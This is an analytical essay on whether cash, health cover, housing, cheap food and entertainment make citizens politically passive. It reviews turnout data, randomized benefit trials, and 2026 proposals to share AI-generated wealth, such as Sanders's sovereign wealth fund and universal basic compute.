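This table shows turnout in presidential elections and the obesity rate from the official survey closest to each election. The turnout figures are rounded estimates for eligible voters, based on political scientist Michael McDonald's work.

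| Election | Turnout | Obesity, ages 20–74 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 64% | 13.4% |
| 1980 | 54% | 15.0% |
| 1992 | 58% | 23.2% |
| 2000 | 54% | 30.9% |
| 2008 | 62% | 34.3% |
| 2016 | 60% | 40.0% |
| 2020 | 66% | 42.8% |
| 2024 | 64% | 40.8% |

Turnout fell by 10 points between 1960 and 1980, when obesity hardly changed. From 2000 to 2020 both rose by about 12 points, and the 2020 turnout was the highest since 1900. That rise doesn't show that gaining weight makes people vote, and the figures for 1960 and 2000 are no better evidence that it stops them, though someone who saw only those two years might easily think so.

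Turnout doesn't follow screen time either. Americans watched roughly an hour and a half of television a day in 1965, much less than now. Gaming grew quickly among the young after 2010, yet turnout among citizens under 30 rose from 20 percent in the 2014 congressional elections to 36 percent in 2018. People over 65 watch by far the most television, and about three-quarters of them vote in presidential elections, compared with about half of people under 25. But people with less education watch more television than graduates and vote less. Comparisons between these groups can support either side, because age and education affect voting in many other ways.

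US voter turnout reached a 120-year high in 2020, when Americans had more cheap food and screens than ever, so these can't have overwhelmed every other influence on voting. But a modest reduction in turnout could easily be hidden in the national figures, because close and bitter elections brought people out that year and many states made it easier to vote by mail. Gentzkow had to compare cities to find such an effect for early television.

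Protests are harder to count, because no single source covers the whole period. One large collection of American protests, based on New York Times reports, covers 1960 to 1995. Another, the Crowd Counting Consortium, began in 2017 and also uses local news and social media, so it finds many small events the first would have missed. The biggest days are easier to compare. About 2 million people joined the nationwide protest against the Vietnam War in October 1969, roughly 1 percent of the population. Estimates for the "No Kings" protests against President Trump in October 2025 are mostly between 5 and 7 million, or 1.5 to 2 percent. In polls from June 2020, between 15 and 26 million people said they had joined protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Some of them probably hadn't, but even a fraction of that number would be very large.

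So Americans have not become quiet in the way people worried about bread and circuses would expect, but they may have become less organized. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), Robert Putnam documented a long decline in clubs, local meetings and other organized activity, and guessed that electronic entertainment caused about a quarter of it. Union membership has also fallen from about a third of workers in the 1950s to about a tenth, though employers and labor laws had a lot to do with that. Organizations can keep pressure on a government for years after a march ends. If entertainment has weakened Americans politically, the damage is more likely to be in their organizations than in turnout.

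### Does bad health stop people from voting?

Abundance could also reduce voting by making people ill. Surveys in many countries find that people in poor health vote less. Much of this is because poor people are more likely to be ill and, for other reasons, less likely to vote, but illness can also make it hard to get to a polling station or wait in line.

The effect of illness on voting depends on the illness. Sarah Gollust and Wendy Rahn found in *The Bodies Politic* (2015) that Americans with heart disease were less likely to have voted in 2008 than similar people without it, while people with cancer were more likely to have voted. Cancer patients may have had more support from organizations and family, or more reason to care about health policy.

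Illness certainly reduces voting when it kills people. Javier Rodriguez and colleagues calculated in 2015 that if Black Americans had died at the same rates as white Americans between 1970 and 2004, about a million more Black people would have voted in the 2004 election. Cheap food caused only some of those extra deaths, and many were related to poverty, violence and worse medical care. But the calculation shows that a group can lose political power through bad health even if its surviving members remain just as politically active.

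Obesity itself probably has too small an effect on turnout to see in national figures. Even if being obese made a person 5 percentage points less likely to vote, which is a high guess, the whole rise in obesity since 1960 would have lowered national turnout by only about 1.4 points.

### Who profits

Farmers get little of the money spent on cheap food. Farms received 18.5 cents of each dollar that Americans spent on groceries in 2024, and 7.1 cents of each dollar spent on food away from home, such as in restaurants, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. The rest went to companies that process, transport, sell and cook the food, and to their workers and suppliers. Because raw calories cost so little, a company makes more money by turning them into something people will pay extra for and eat a lot of.

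Food companies benefit when people overeat, but they have no general interest in political obedience, because protesters buy their products too. Appetite drugs threaten their sales more than protests do. Researchers at Cornell University found that American households cut their grocery spending by about 5 percent within six months of a member starting a GLP-1 drug. Drug companies, in turn, make money from treating the harm that overeating does, though neither industry planned this arrangement.

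Media companies sell people's attention to advertisers, and political anger holds attention very well, so their coverage can work against a ruler who wants a quiet public. In 2016 Les Moonves, the head of the television network CBS, said of that year's presidential campaign, "It may not be good for America, but it's damn good for CBS."

Companies want the public to be quiet about the rules that affect their profits, but cheap pleasures have not protected them very well. Voters in Berkeley, California, could buy all the soda they wanted, but they still approved a tax on sugary drinks in 2014. San Francisco, Oakland and Albany followed two years later. Drinks companies responded by paying to put a measure on the state ballot that would have made it much harder for cities to raise any tax. They withdrew it in June 2018, after legislators who feared the measure agreed to ban new local soda taxes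 until 2031.

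## What happens to political life when people are given money, health cover or homes

Cheap food and television reached nearly everyone in rich countries, so researchers have few people without them to use as a comparison. Money, health insurance and homes are easier to study because governments and charities, when they had too little for everyone, have sometimes chosen recipients by lottery. The winners and losers of a lottery are alike on average except for the prize. If provision makes people passive, the winners should vote less, care less about politics or make fewer demands than the losers.

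### A thousand dollars a month

Between 2020 and 2023, two American nonprofits gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month with no conditions. Another 2,000 people from the same applicant pool got $50 a month. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped pay for the trial. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900, which the larger payment raised by 40 percent (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*).

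The money came from charities, so recipients had no reason to thank a government for it, and no government could take it away. This rules out buying off and dependence as explanations, so the result is a fairly clean test of sedation.

The money did not make recipients politically passive. *Key Findings*, by OpenResearch, which ran the study, combines surveys, official voting records and long interviews. Recipients voted as often as the comparison group, and their party loyalties, trust in institutions and support for democracy did not significantly change. Some did sound like Huxley's citizens, including one who said that "my personal peace" mattered more than anything happening in the outside world. But people in the comparison group gave similar reasons for avoiding politics, such as the anger in the news and a lack of energy to follow it, so the money probably wasn't the cause.

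The result is equally disappointing for people who hope a basic income would make the poor more politically active. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, and many political scientists think this is partly because money makes it easier to take part. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, a separate paper on the same trial, rules out an effect on turnout as large as the gap usually found between people whose incomes differ by the amount of the payments.

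A few attitudes did shift. Recipients felt slightly warmer toward people of their own and other races, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. They also viewed their state's governor more favorably, though the governors had nothing to do with the payments. The researchers suspect that people in a better mood rate everything a little higher. Recipients also seemed to think work was more important, and some evidence suggests they became more willing to require it for government help.

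Recipients' employment rate was 4.1 percentage points lower than the comparison group's, and they and their partners each worked one to two hours a week less. Most of the time they gained went to leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no meaningful increase in time spent on childcare, exercise, self-improvement or seeing friends. Recipients were happier than the comparison group in the first year, but not in the second or third. A ruler who used a fixed payment to keep people content might find that the effect soon wore off.

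Other trials found different effects on employment. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted at least 122 American pilot programs between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 randomized trials with published employment results, recipients were on average 0.8 percentage points more likely to have a job. But only four of those trials paid 500 people or more, and small trials give erratic results.

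*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, argues from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. It mixes randomized trials with weaker studies and recipients' own accounts. The OpenResearch trial is a better guide to the effects of a large payment because it lasted three years and 96 percent of participants answered the final survey.

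### Cherokee children and a casino

Three years may be too short to change people's political habits. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, opened a casino in the 1990s and began paying part of the profits to every adult member, whether or not they worked. The payments averaged about $4,700 a year. Researchers had been following local children since 1993 for a mental health study, so they already had data on Cherokee families and their non-Indian neighbors, who weren't eligible for the money.

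For *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (2018), Akee, Copeland and colleagues matched the children and their parents to voting records. The payments made no difference to how often the parents voted, however poor they had been. But children from poorer families, who were between 13 and 17 when the payments began, voted more as adults, by 8 to 20 percentage points depending on the age group and the measure of voting. Voting did not change among children from better-off families.

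The poorer children may have voted more because the money helped them finish high school on time and develop social skills. They can't have copied their parents, whose voting had not changed. The published version, *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2020), concludes that voting depends on abilities people acquire long before they are old enough to vote. These children grew up to be more active citizens than they would otherwise have been, whereas Tocqueville feared that a state that supplied people's needs would keep them in permanent childhood.

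The tribe did not hand out the money by lottery, so other changes in the lives of Cherokee teenagers, such as the services the tribe also funded with casino profits, could explain part of the effect. The voting records cover American elections, not the tribal elections in which members choose the government that controls the casino money, so they don't show whether the payments made people watch that government more or less closely.

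### Health insurance in Oregon

In 2008 Oregon had room for about 10,000 more people in Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes. About 90,000 entered a lottery for the chance to apply. Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein compared the lottery's winners and losers in *The Impact of Medicaid Expansion on Voter Participation* (2019) and estimated that Medicaid raised turnout in the November 2008 presidential election by about 7 percent, or two to three extra voters for every hundred people covered. The effect had disappeared by the 2010 congressional elections.

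Much of the increase seems to have come from people who registered to vote for the first time. Federal law requires public benefits offices to offer applicants a registration form, so some of the winners may have voted because they were offered the form rather than because they felt healthier or more secure. Medicaid improved people's mental health and protected them from medical bills without making them withdraw from politics, and an earlier analysis of the lottery found that it had no significant effect on employment.

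### Why homes made people louder in Mumbai

Researchers disagree most sharply about housing. In Mumbai, a state agency sold apartments well below the market price to lottery winners, who could live in them or rent them out. *Subsidizing Homeownership Builds Wealth, Changes Attitudes, and Generates Urban Civic Participation* (Kumar 2020) reports that this made the winners more active citizens. They said they made more demands for better local services than people who had entered the lottery and lost, and they knew more about how the city's government worked. Even winners who rented out their apartments made more demands, so the increase wasn't only due to complaints about conditions in a new neighborhood.

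Kumar (2021), in *The housing quality, income, and human capital effects of subsidized homes*, found that winners also had higher incomes after three to five years and were more likely to have a job. The gains in work and education were largest among the young. Winners made these gains even though they lived in neighborhoods with worse schools and fewer people in work.

Kumar thinks wealth gives people the power to make demands and a reason to make them. An apartment owner stands to lose money if the street outside floods every monsoon, so she has a reason to pester the city about the drains. Kumar (2025), in *Voice*, adds that owning a home gives people dignity, which makes them more confident when they deal with officials. The evidence that winners make more demands comes from interviews, and some winners may have exaggerated. Still, more demands are the opposite of what a government would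 want if it had sold cheap apartments to keep people quiet.

In a federal experiment in the United States, the offer of a housing voucher made people less likely to vote. Between 1994 and 1998, the experiment, called Moving to Opportunity, recruited about 4,600 families who lived in public housing in poor parts of five large cities. A lottery gave some families vouchers toward the rent of a private home in a neighborhood with little poverty. Others got vouchers they could use anywhere, and the rest got none. Claudine Gay measured the effect on turnout in *Moving to Opportunity* (2012) by matching the adults to voting records.

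Gay attributes this to the move itself, which cut people off from the friends and neighbors who had drawn them into politics. It can also look like sedation, especially since other researchers found that families who moved were happier years later. But the OpenResearch trial supports Gay's explanation, because its recipients also became happier for a while and did not vote any less.

The Mumbai winners gained apartments they could sell one day, while the American families were subsidized tenants both before and after the experiment. The Mumbai apartments were also in buildings full of other winners, who had the same leaks and the same officials to complain to. The American families had to find homes one at a time among strangers. The different measures may also explain some of the disagreement, since Gay counted votes and Kumar asked about demands on local government, and a person can easily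 do less of one and more of the other.

The Cherokee payments seem to have increased voting in the long term, but Moving to Opportunity did not. In *The Long-Term Effects of Neighborhood Disadvantage on Voting Behavior*, Elizabeth Mitchell Elder, Ryan Enos and Tali Mendelberg followed the children into adulthood and found that those whose families had been offered vouchers were no more likely to vote than those whose families had not. They think the vouchers didn't reduce the children's poverty enough to affect whether they voted.

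### The same money with fewer conditions

A Finnish experiment comes close to testing dependence, because it changed the conditions of a benefit more than its size. In January 2017 the government began paying a basic income of 560 euros a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people. The payments continued for two years even if recipients found a job or stopped looking for one. About 173,000 other people stayed on unemployment benefits worth about the same. They could lose those benefits if they stopped looking for work, though they could still claim other help.

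*Policy feedback and voter turnout*, by Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, uses official records of who voted in the local elections that April. Turnout was 36 percent in the comparison group and 2.9 percentage points higher among people with the basic income, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard for ruling out chance. The paper also groups people by how likely they were to vote, predicted from characteristics such as age, education and earlier income, and estimates the effect separately for each group.

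| | Least likely to vote (bottom quarter) | In between (middle half) | Most likely to vote (top quarter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout without basic income, 2017 | 20% | 35% | 54% |
| Effect of basic income, 2017 | −1.1 points | +6.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Turnout without basic income, 2019 | 38% | 51% | 69% |
| Effect of basic income, 2019 | −4.2 points | +4.9 points | −1.0 points |

Only the effects in the middle column are statistically significant. The 2017 effect equals about a quarter of the usual gap in turnout between unemployed and employed Finns. The 2019 parliamentary election was held after the payments had ended, so people weren't voting to protect them. In the 2021 local elections the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

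The increase in voting seems to have come from people who stayed unemployed, whose income was much the same as the comparison group's. People who found work and kept the basic income had more money than before but did not vote more. Too few people found work for the difference between the two groups to be certain. If the difference is real, people voted more because nobody could threaten to stop their money rather than because they had more of it.

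Recipients also trusted parliament, politicians and other people more, and were more likely to feel they could influence society. They became more likely to vote, though a government might like their trust because trusting citizens ask fewer questions. The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on turnout because it comes from a survey that only 28 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the comparison group answered.

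The unconditional basic income had no effect on employment in the first year and perhaps a small positive effect in the second. Recipients who stayed unemployed tried about as hard to find work as other unemployed people. Recipients didn't have to draw up an employment plan with an official, but 65 percent did, compared with 70 percent of the comparison group.

These results call for caution because only 655 of the 2,000 recipients lived in places with electronic voting records. The first election also came about three months after a letter told recipients they were part of a famous experiment, and they had received two payments close together around New Year, so some of the extra votes may have come from excitement.

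### Caseworkers and pension checks

American research suggests why the terms of a benefit might matter so much. In *Lessons of Welfare* (1999), Joe Soss compared people on Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main cash program for poor families, with people on federal disability insurance. Caseworkers could summon mothers on family aid, question them about their private lives and cut their payments. The mothers learned that complaining was useless and might be dangerous, and many assumed that the rest of the government worked the same way. People on disability insurance dealt with an agency that followed clearer rules, and they were more likely to think it would listen.

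In a national survey, people on family aid were less likely to vote than similar people who weren't on it, but this wasn't true of people on disability insurance. As Hirvonen and colleagues note, recipients of family aid were confident in themselves. They were proud of having worked out how to get help from a difficult system, but they doubted that anyone in government cared what they thought.

Party activists in Venezuela wanted to know whether people who relied on food boxes had voted. American caseworkers had no reason to care, but their power over payments was enough to teach people to keep quiet, without anyone planning it. Soss also found that mothers on family aid had a better opinion of government if they had taken part in Head Start, a preschool program that gives parents a role in running it.

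Soss could not assign people to programs at random, and mothers on family aid may have had other reasons to distrust the government. But Sara Watson found a similar pattern in Britain, where people whose benefits came with more conditions took less part in politics. Together with the Finnish trial, her finding makes it likely that the conditions themselves partly explain the lower trust and participation.

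A benefit paid under fixed rules can have the opposite effect. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Louise Campbell describes how Social Security, the American public pension, helped turn older people into the country's most politically active citizens. In the 1950s they were less active than younger adults. As pensions grew, more of them could afford to retire, and they had time to take part in politics and an income to defend. Politicians and organizations such as AARP, the lobby for older Americans, then had a reason to mobilize them.

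Richer people usually contact politicians more than poorer people do, but Campbell found that among older people, poorer ones contacted them more about Social Security because they relied on it more. In May 1981 President Reagan proposed deep cuts to Social Security benefits for people who retired early. Eight days later, after an uproar, the Senate rejected the idea by 96 votes to 0.

Retirees depend on their pensions at least as much as mothers depended on family aid. But no official can stop one woman's pension because she wrote an angry letter, so she can speak up without risking it, and her dependence on it gives her a reason to. Campbell's history doesn't isolate the effect of pensions, because older people also became better educated over these decades. Retirees had also paid into the system while they worked, so they felt they had earned their pensions. People who had never had a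 job might not defend a payment with the same confidence.

### Gratitude to the government

Some people who know that a government is paying them support it in return. In 2005 a new left-wing government in Uruguay started PANES, a program for about the poorest tenth of households. It paid a monthly sum worth about half of a typical recipient household's previous income. Officials used a poverty score to decide who qualified, and families did not know the formula. In *Government Transfers and Political Support* (2011), Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito could therefore compare households just below the cutoff with nearly identical ones just above it.

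Recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the government to the previous one. This preference lasted after the program ended in 2007, so they weren't supporting the government out of fear that it would stop the payments. They may have been grateful, or may have concluded that this government cared about people like them and would help them again.

Support like this counts as pacification and is closest to buying off. But any elected government hopes to win votes with popular policies. The recipients kept their votes and could change their minds. Voting is compulsory in Uruguay, so turnout can't show whether they also became less interested in politics.

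Evidence from Mexico is less clear. Progresa, which began in 1997, paid poor rural mothers if their children went to school and the family attended a clinic. The government chose at random which of 506 villages would get it first. Ana De La O reported in *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?* (2013) that turnout in the 2000 presidential election was 7 percent higher, and the ruling party's share of the vote 9 percent higher, in villages that had been in the program longer. Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera reexamined the data in 2020 and, after correcting errors, found that Progresa had no detectable effect on turnout or on support for the ruling party.

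The correction removes a popular example of cash winning votes, but it doesn't support the claim that cash keeps people from voting either. The ruling party also lost the presidency that year, for the first time in seven decades.

### Temporary payments in a working economy

Everyone in the OpenResearch trial knew that the money would stop after three years, and recipients looked harder for jobs in the final year. People who expected the payments to last for life might have drifted further from work, and perhaps from politics. The longest-running evidence from a whole population comes from Alaska, which has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Hannah Loeffler compared Alaska with other states and found that the dividend raised voter turnout for almost 20 years. But other things also changed in Alaska over that time, and the dividend has usually been between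 $300 and $2,000 a year, which is too little to live on.

Most of these studies also measure whether individuals vote, which is only part of political life. Giving money to 1,000 people scattered across two large states leaves the parties, unions and employers around them as they were, so a trial that compares individuals can't detect how these would change if everyone received a payment. Politicians would then compete over the size of the payment, and employers might have to raise wages to attract workers. Unions could gain members who no longer feared losing their jobs, or lose members because fewer people had jobs.

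None of the trials tests neglect either. The Finnish government still wanted its unemployed citizens to find jobs and pay taxes, and American politicians still needed the votes of people on Medicaid. Recipients in Texas and Illinois who stopped working still lived among people who had jobs and could strike if things got bad enough. No experiment has yet put people in a society where their neighbors have stopped working too.

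## Proposals to share the wealth from AI

Several of the people building AI expect it to leave many others without work, and say governments should prepare to support them. During 2026, politicians from both major American parties proposed ways to do this. Congress had passed none of the proposals by December, and some are little more than a few sentences long, but they differ in what people would get and who could take it away.

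### Musk, Amodei and Altman

Musk's plan is the vaguest. In April he called for a "universal high income" without saying how much it would be or where the money would come from. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) notes that Musk has also predicted an end to poverty and told people they won't need savings. Anyone who stopped saving on that advice would depend entirely on the payments.

Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would mean nearly doubling federal tax revenue, according to a 2019 study co-written by the economist Jesse Rothstein. Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*, a summary of a Washington Post article, cites the study. Rothstein told the Post that the money could come only from massive taxes on the people who own the machines, and that it was "a nice surprise" to hear Musk advocating that. Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, called Musk's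 promise "a marketing tactic" to stop people getting angry about losing their jobs. If Santens is right, Musk is trying to keep people quiet with the promise alone.

In a June essay quoted in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that if AI permanently and greatly reduces demand for labor, many workers will probably need long-term income support. He suggests paying for a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. He also mentions "universal capital accounts", which would give people their own investments.

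Altman was once enthusiastic about basic income and helped pay for the largest American trial of it. In 2021 he proposed an American Equity Fund, which would tax large companies and private land at 2.5 percent a year and pay every adult a dividend. He later told the podcaster Theo Von that he would prefer people to have "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates". In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks quotes him as saying more recently that he no longer believes in basic income as much as he once did. He now wants collective ownership of either company shares or "compute" (computing power).

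### A public stake in AI companies

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government...*, relays a Financial Times report from July that Altman had suggested a version in which leading AI companies would each give 5 percent of their shares to an American fund. The offer may not be real, as Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, cites a later Washington Sun report that Altman had privately denied any such plan.

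President Trump likes the idea too. In June he spoke of giving the public "pieces" of AI companies, which would make them partners and "very rich". Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out that there was no legal way to do this, though Trump's government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. In October Trump told TIME "I might", so he was still undecided.

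James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas's November 2026 Senate election, put an "AI dividend" at the center of his economic platform. In *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*, Knight (2026) reports Talarico's argument that AI companies use the public's intellectual property, so "we want our royalty checks". Royalties are money the payer owes, so calling the checks royalties makes them harder to present as a gift.

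The most detailed proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Bernie Sanders introduced in the Senate on June 18, 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. The bill would require every company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI or advanced robotics to issue new shares to the fund until the fund owned half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving its existing owners' stake. Companies with other businesses would have to split off the AI part first.

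A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and elect as many company directors as those shares allowed. These directors could legally put workers' welfare and public safety ahead of profit. Sanders wants the public to be able to "stand up and say no" to harmful decisions, such as ones that would put many people out of work.

The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, with no more than four from one party. He could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That may not protect them much, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of other independent agencies, protected by similarly worded laws, while they challenged their dismissals.

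Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to create an AI sovereign wealth fund would not give anyone a right to a particular sum. It would authorize Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, less costs, but Congress would still have to vote for the money and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of checks. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, says the bill would "guarantee" that AI's benefits improve everyone's life. The payments are less secure than that suggests.

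Alaska's oil dividend shows how much such a payment can vary. The bill lists it as $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Part of the 2022 payment was one-time help with energy costs, but Alaska's politicians also decide each year how much to pay.

According to Roll Call, the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will expire if it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027. By September, Sanders had moved on to a bill that would ban superintelligent AI (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

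| | What people would get | Who would pay | Who would set the amount | Could someone stop it or add conditions? | What say recipients would have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's checks | Cash | The federal government | Congress | Congress could | Their vote in elections |
| Amodei's income support | Cash or investment accounts | AI companies or investors, through taxes | Congress | Congress could, though less easily with accounts people own | Their vote in elections |
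| Altman's reported 5% fund and Trump's public stake | A share in AI companies | The companies | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Talarico's dividend | Cash from AI profits | AI companies | Congress | Congress could | Their vote in elections |
| Sanders's fund | Cash, public services or both | Existing owners of AI companies | Congress, up to 5% of the fund a year | Congress could | Elections, and a public commission with half the votes in each company |
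| Altman's computing shares | Computing power | AI companies | Undecided | The company running the computers might | Some, if people could withhold their shares |

An equal payment to everyone would be hard to use against individuals, just as Egypt's governments couldn't single out troublemakers when anyone could buy subsidized bread. But the Sanders bill doesn't require equal payments. It lets Congress decide how to make them, and Congress could limit the checks to people who work or have no criminal record.

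### Could $1,000 a year sedate anyone?

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current prices. Paying out 5 percent of that each year would take $350 billion, or about $1,020 a year ($85 a month) for each of roughly 342 million Americans. In the OpenResearch trial, people received nearly as much every month as this dividend would pay in a year, and it didn't make them vote less. So $85 a month is very unlikely to make anyone politically passive. A 5 percent stake in the same companies would pay each person only about $100 a year.

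Even a small dividend can change what people argue about. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor of Alaska in 2018 after promising a much larger oil dividend. The next year he cut spending on the state university and other services, partly to pay for it, and opponents began a campaign to remove him from office. Alaskans were still interested in politics, but the dividend had forced a choice between cash for everyone and services that some of them relied on.

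The fund might not produce even $1,000 for each American. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from AI companies' dividends, but admitted that many of these companies aren't profitable. Cameron argues that technology companies reinvest most of what they earn, so their dividends are about a tenth of what Sanders needs. At that rate each person would get around $100 a year. The fund could raise more by selling shares, but it would lose votes with every sale. Cameron concludes that the government can't keep using the same shares both to control the companies and to pay for checks. The commission could use its votes to demand bigger dividends, but then the companies would have less to invest and would probably grow more slowly.

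If AI companies become far more valuable, the payments could be large enough to live on. To pay everyone $12,000 a year, the fund would have to be worth about $82 trillion, nearly 12 times Sanders's estimate. It would produce $4.1 trillion a year, almost 80 percent of what the federal government collected in 2025. The United States would start to look like a rentier state, though one with elections. At the companies' current valuations, the fund's income would equal only about 7 percent of federal revenue, so the government would still depend on taxpayers.

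A more immediate danger is that the government may shield AI companies from regulation and competition to protect the fund's profits. Zuckerman (2026) warns of this in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* and draws a comparison with Norway's oil fund. Norway's fund is worth more than $390,000 per citizen, while Sanders's would be worth about $20,000 per American. Norway's fund also invests only abroad, so its government doesn't regulate most of the companies it owns. The American government would own half of the companies it most needed to regulate, and any rule that reduced their profits could also reduce the public's checks. Voters might accept weaker rules in return for bigger payments, which would be a form of buying them off. The commission's duty to protect workers and public safety would partly counteract this.

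### Payments that leave ownership alone

Most critics of the technology industry's plans worry less about the size of the payments than about who would own the AI. Betteridge made a version of this complaint by comparing the plans to the Roman grain dole. Noreena Hertz, an honorary professor at University College London, makes another in a January 2026 essay also called *Silicon Valley Socialism*. She points out that Altman's American Equity Fund would share the returns from AI but leave the chips, models and platforms with a few very rich people. Everyone else would get enough to live on, she argues, "but not enough to challenge those in power."

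Hertz also argues that owners rarely volunteer to share their wealth once they have secured it, so waiting until AI has made them richer is a mistake. Most countries have no leading AI companies to tax, yet their workers could lose their jobs to American or Chinese software. None of the American plans above would send money to people abroad, even though their writing and data help train AI. The Egyptian farmers who fed Rome were likewise left off the list for free grain. Hertz suggests an international fund, paid for by a small levy on the largest AI and cloud companies, for the countries that automation hurts most.

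Ava Liu, a researcher at Harvard Law School, argues in *Beyond Redistribution* that the trouble starts before any money is redistributed, when companies decide what to automate. Talk of a basic income, Liu argues, makes job losses look like a natural event, when they result from managers' choices. Stores installed self-checkout machines, for example, to cut labor costs by making customers do the work. If the state promises to support everyone who loses a job, companies can automate more aggressively and leave taxpayers to pay for that support. Liu wants stronger unions, employee ownership and bargaining across whole industries, so that workers can influence the technology before it replaces them.

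Liu accepts that a basic income would reduce inequality and help people who lose their jobs. She also notes that Altman's American Equity Fund was expected to pay only $13,500 a year after ten years, which would hardly free people from the need to work.

In *AI, Universal Basic Income, and Power*, Bélisle-Pipon (2025) argues that public approval of plans to share the wealth from AI would be a sign of domination. He uses the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term "symbolic violence" for power that works because the people under it accept it as legitimate. On this view, AI's owners cause a problem and then appear generous by offering to relieve it, while everyone else learns to think of themselves as recipients and stops imagining other ways to share wealth and power.

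This would be a subtle kind of pacification, but it's hard to test, because opposition to the plan can be read as a sign that people have seen through it and support as a sign that they have been fooled. People could also take the money knowing why the owners offered it, as German workers did with Bismarck's insurance. Bélisle-Pipon's claim that a basic income doesn't change who controls AI is better supported, because it follows from the terms of the plans.

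Hertz writes that "a stipend can pacify; it can also be tinder for revolt." She argues that people who have enough to live on but no power are unlikely to remain docile forever. She gives no historical examples, but Kuwait is a good one. Kuwaitis stormed parliament in 2011, months after receiving cash and free food. Saudi Arabia, however, stayed mostly calm that year.

Hertz, Liu and Bélisle-Pipon all wrote before Sanders introduced his bill, and their main complaint doesn't apply to it, because the bill would take half the votes in the companies as well as half the ownership. But a commission would cast those votes on the public's behalf, and an American who disliked how it voted could only try to elect a different president or Congress.

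### Two replies to the critics

Matt Bruenig, founder of the People's Policy Project, a left-wing American think tank, has long argued that supporting people who don't work is normal. Slightly more than half of Americans have no job at any given time. Most of them are children, retirees, students, disabled people or people caring for relatives. Ordinary welfare states already support most people in these groups through pensions, child allowances, disability benefits and paid leave. If AI puts more people out of work, governments can start by building on this existing system, with more generous and longer-lasting unemployment benefits.

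Bruenig is right that living on public money doesn't have to make people passive. American retirees live on it, and they vote more than anyone else. But retirees have political allies among workers, who pay the taxes and expect to retire one day. A welfare state would be less secure if most of its money came from a few AI companies that could threaten to leave. Bruenig also wants to change ownership, and in *Social Wealth Fund for America* (2018) he proposed that the government build up a large fund of shares and pay every adult an equal dividend from it.

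The political philosopher Karl Widerquist defends basic income as a source of power. In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), he argues that people without property have to serve people who have it, because the law stops them from using land and other resources to support themselves. An unconditional income large enough to live on would give them what he calls the power to say no. The income must be unconditional, because a person who has to please an official to keep it depends on that official instead of an employer. The Finnish trial, in which some unemployed people seem to have voted more after the government removed the conditions on their benefits, gives this some support.

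Widerquist's argument is also a partial reply to Liu's. Warehouse workers who could afford to quit could more easily demand a say in which jobs the company automated. But refusing to work is a threat only if the company needs workers, and a company about to replace them all would lose little if they quit. A basic income would therefore give people the most power if it came early, while employers still needed them. It would also have to be far larger than Sanders's first dividend, since $85 a month is too little to let people quit their jobs.

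### A share of the computing power

If workers lose their leverage because companies need computers instead of people, one answer is to give everyone a share of the computing power. In 2024 Altman suggested a "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a slice of the computing power behind a future AI model, to use, sell or donate to something like cancer research. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has a related idea called "universal basic provision", which Hertz describes as treating access to powerful AI almost as an entitlement.

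Access alone would give people little leverage. If a citizen's share were just credit with an AI company, the company could see what she used it for and suspend her account. It would have more power over her than the committees that delivered Venezuela's food boxes had over families, because the committees couldn't monitor private conversations. The company could also reserve its best models for paying customers. Bélisle-Pipon makes a similar objection to free access to older models, and argues that people should take part in developing and governing AI as well as using it.

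A legal right to part of a data center's capacity would be worth more. Suppose citizens together owned 40 percent of the country's AI computing power, and companies had to rent it from them each year. If enough people refused to rent to a company that was behaving badly, the company would have to slow down, as a factory does in a strike. One person's refusal would make no difference, so people would need organizations like unions to act together.

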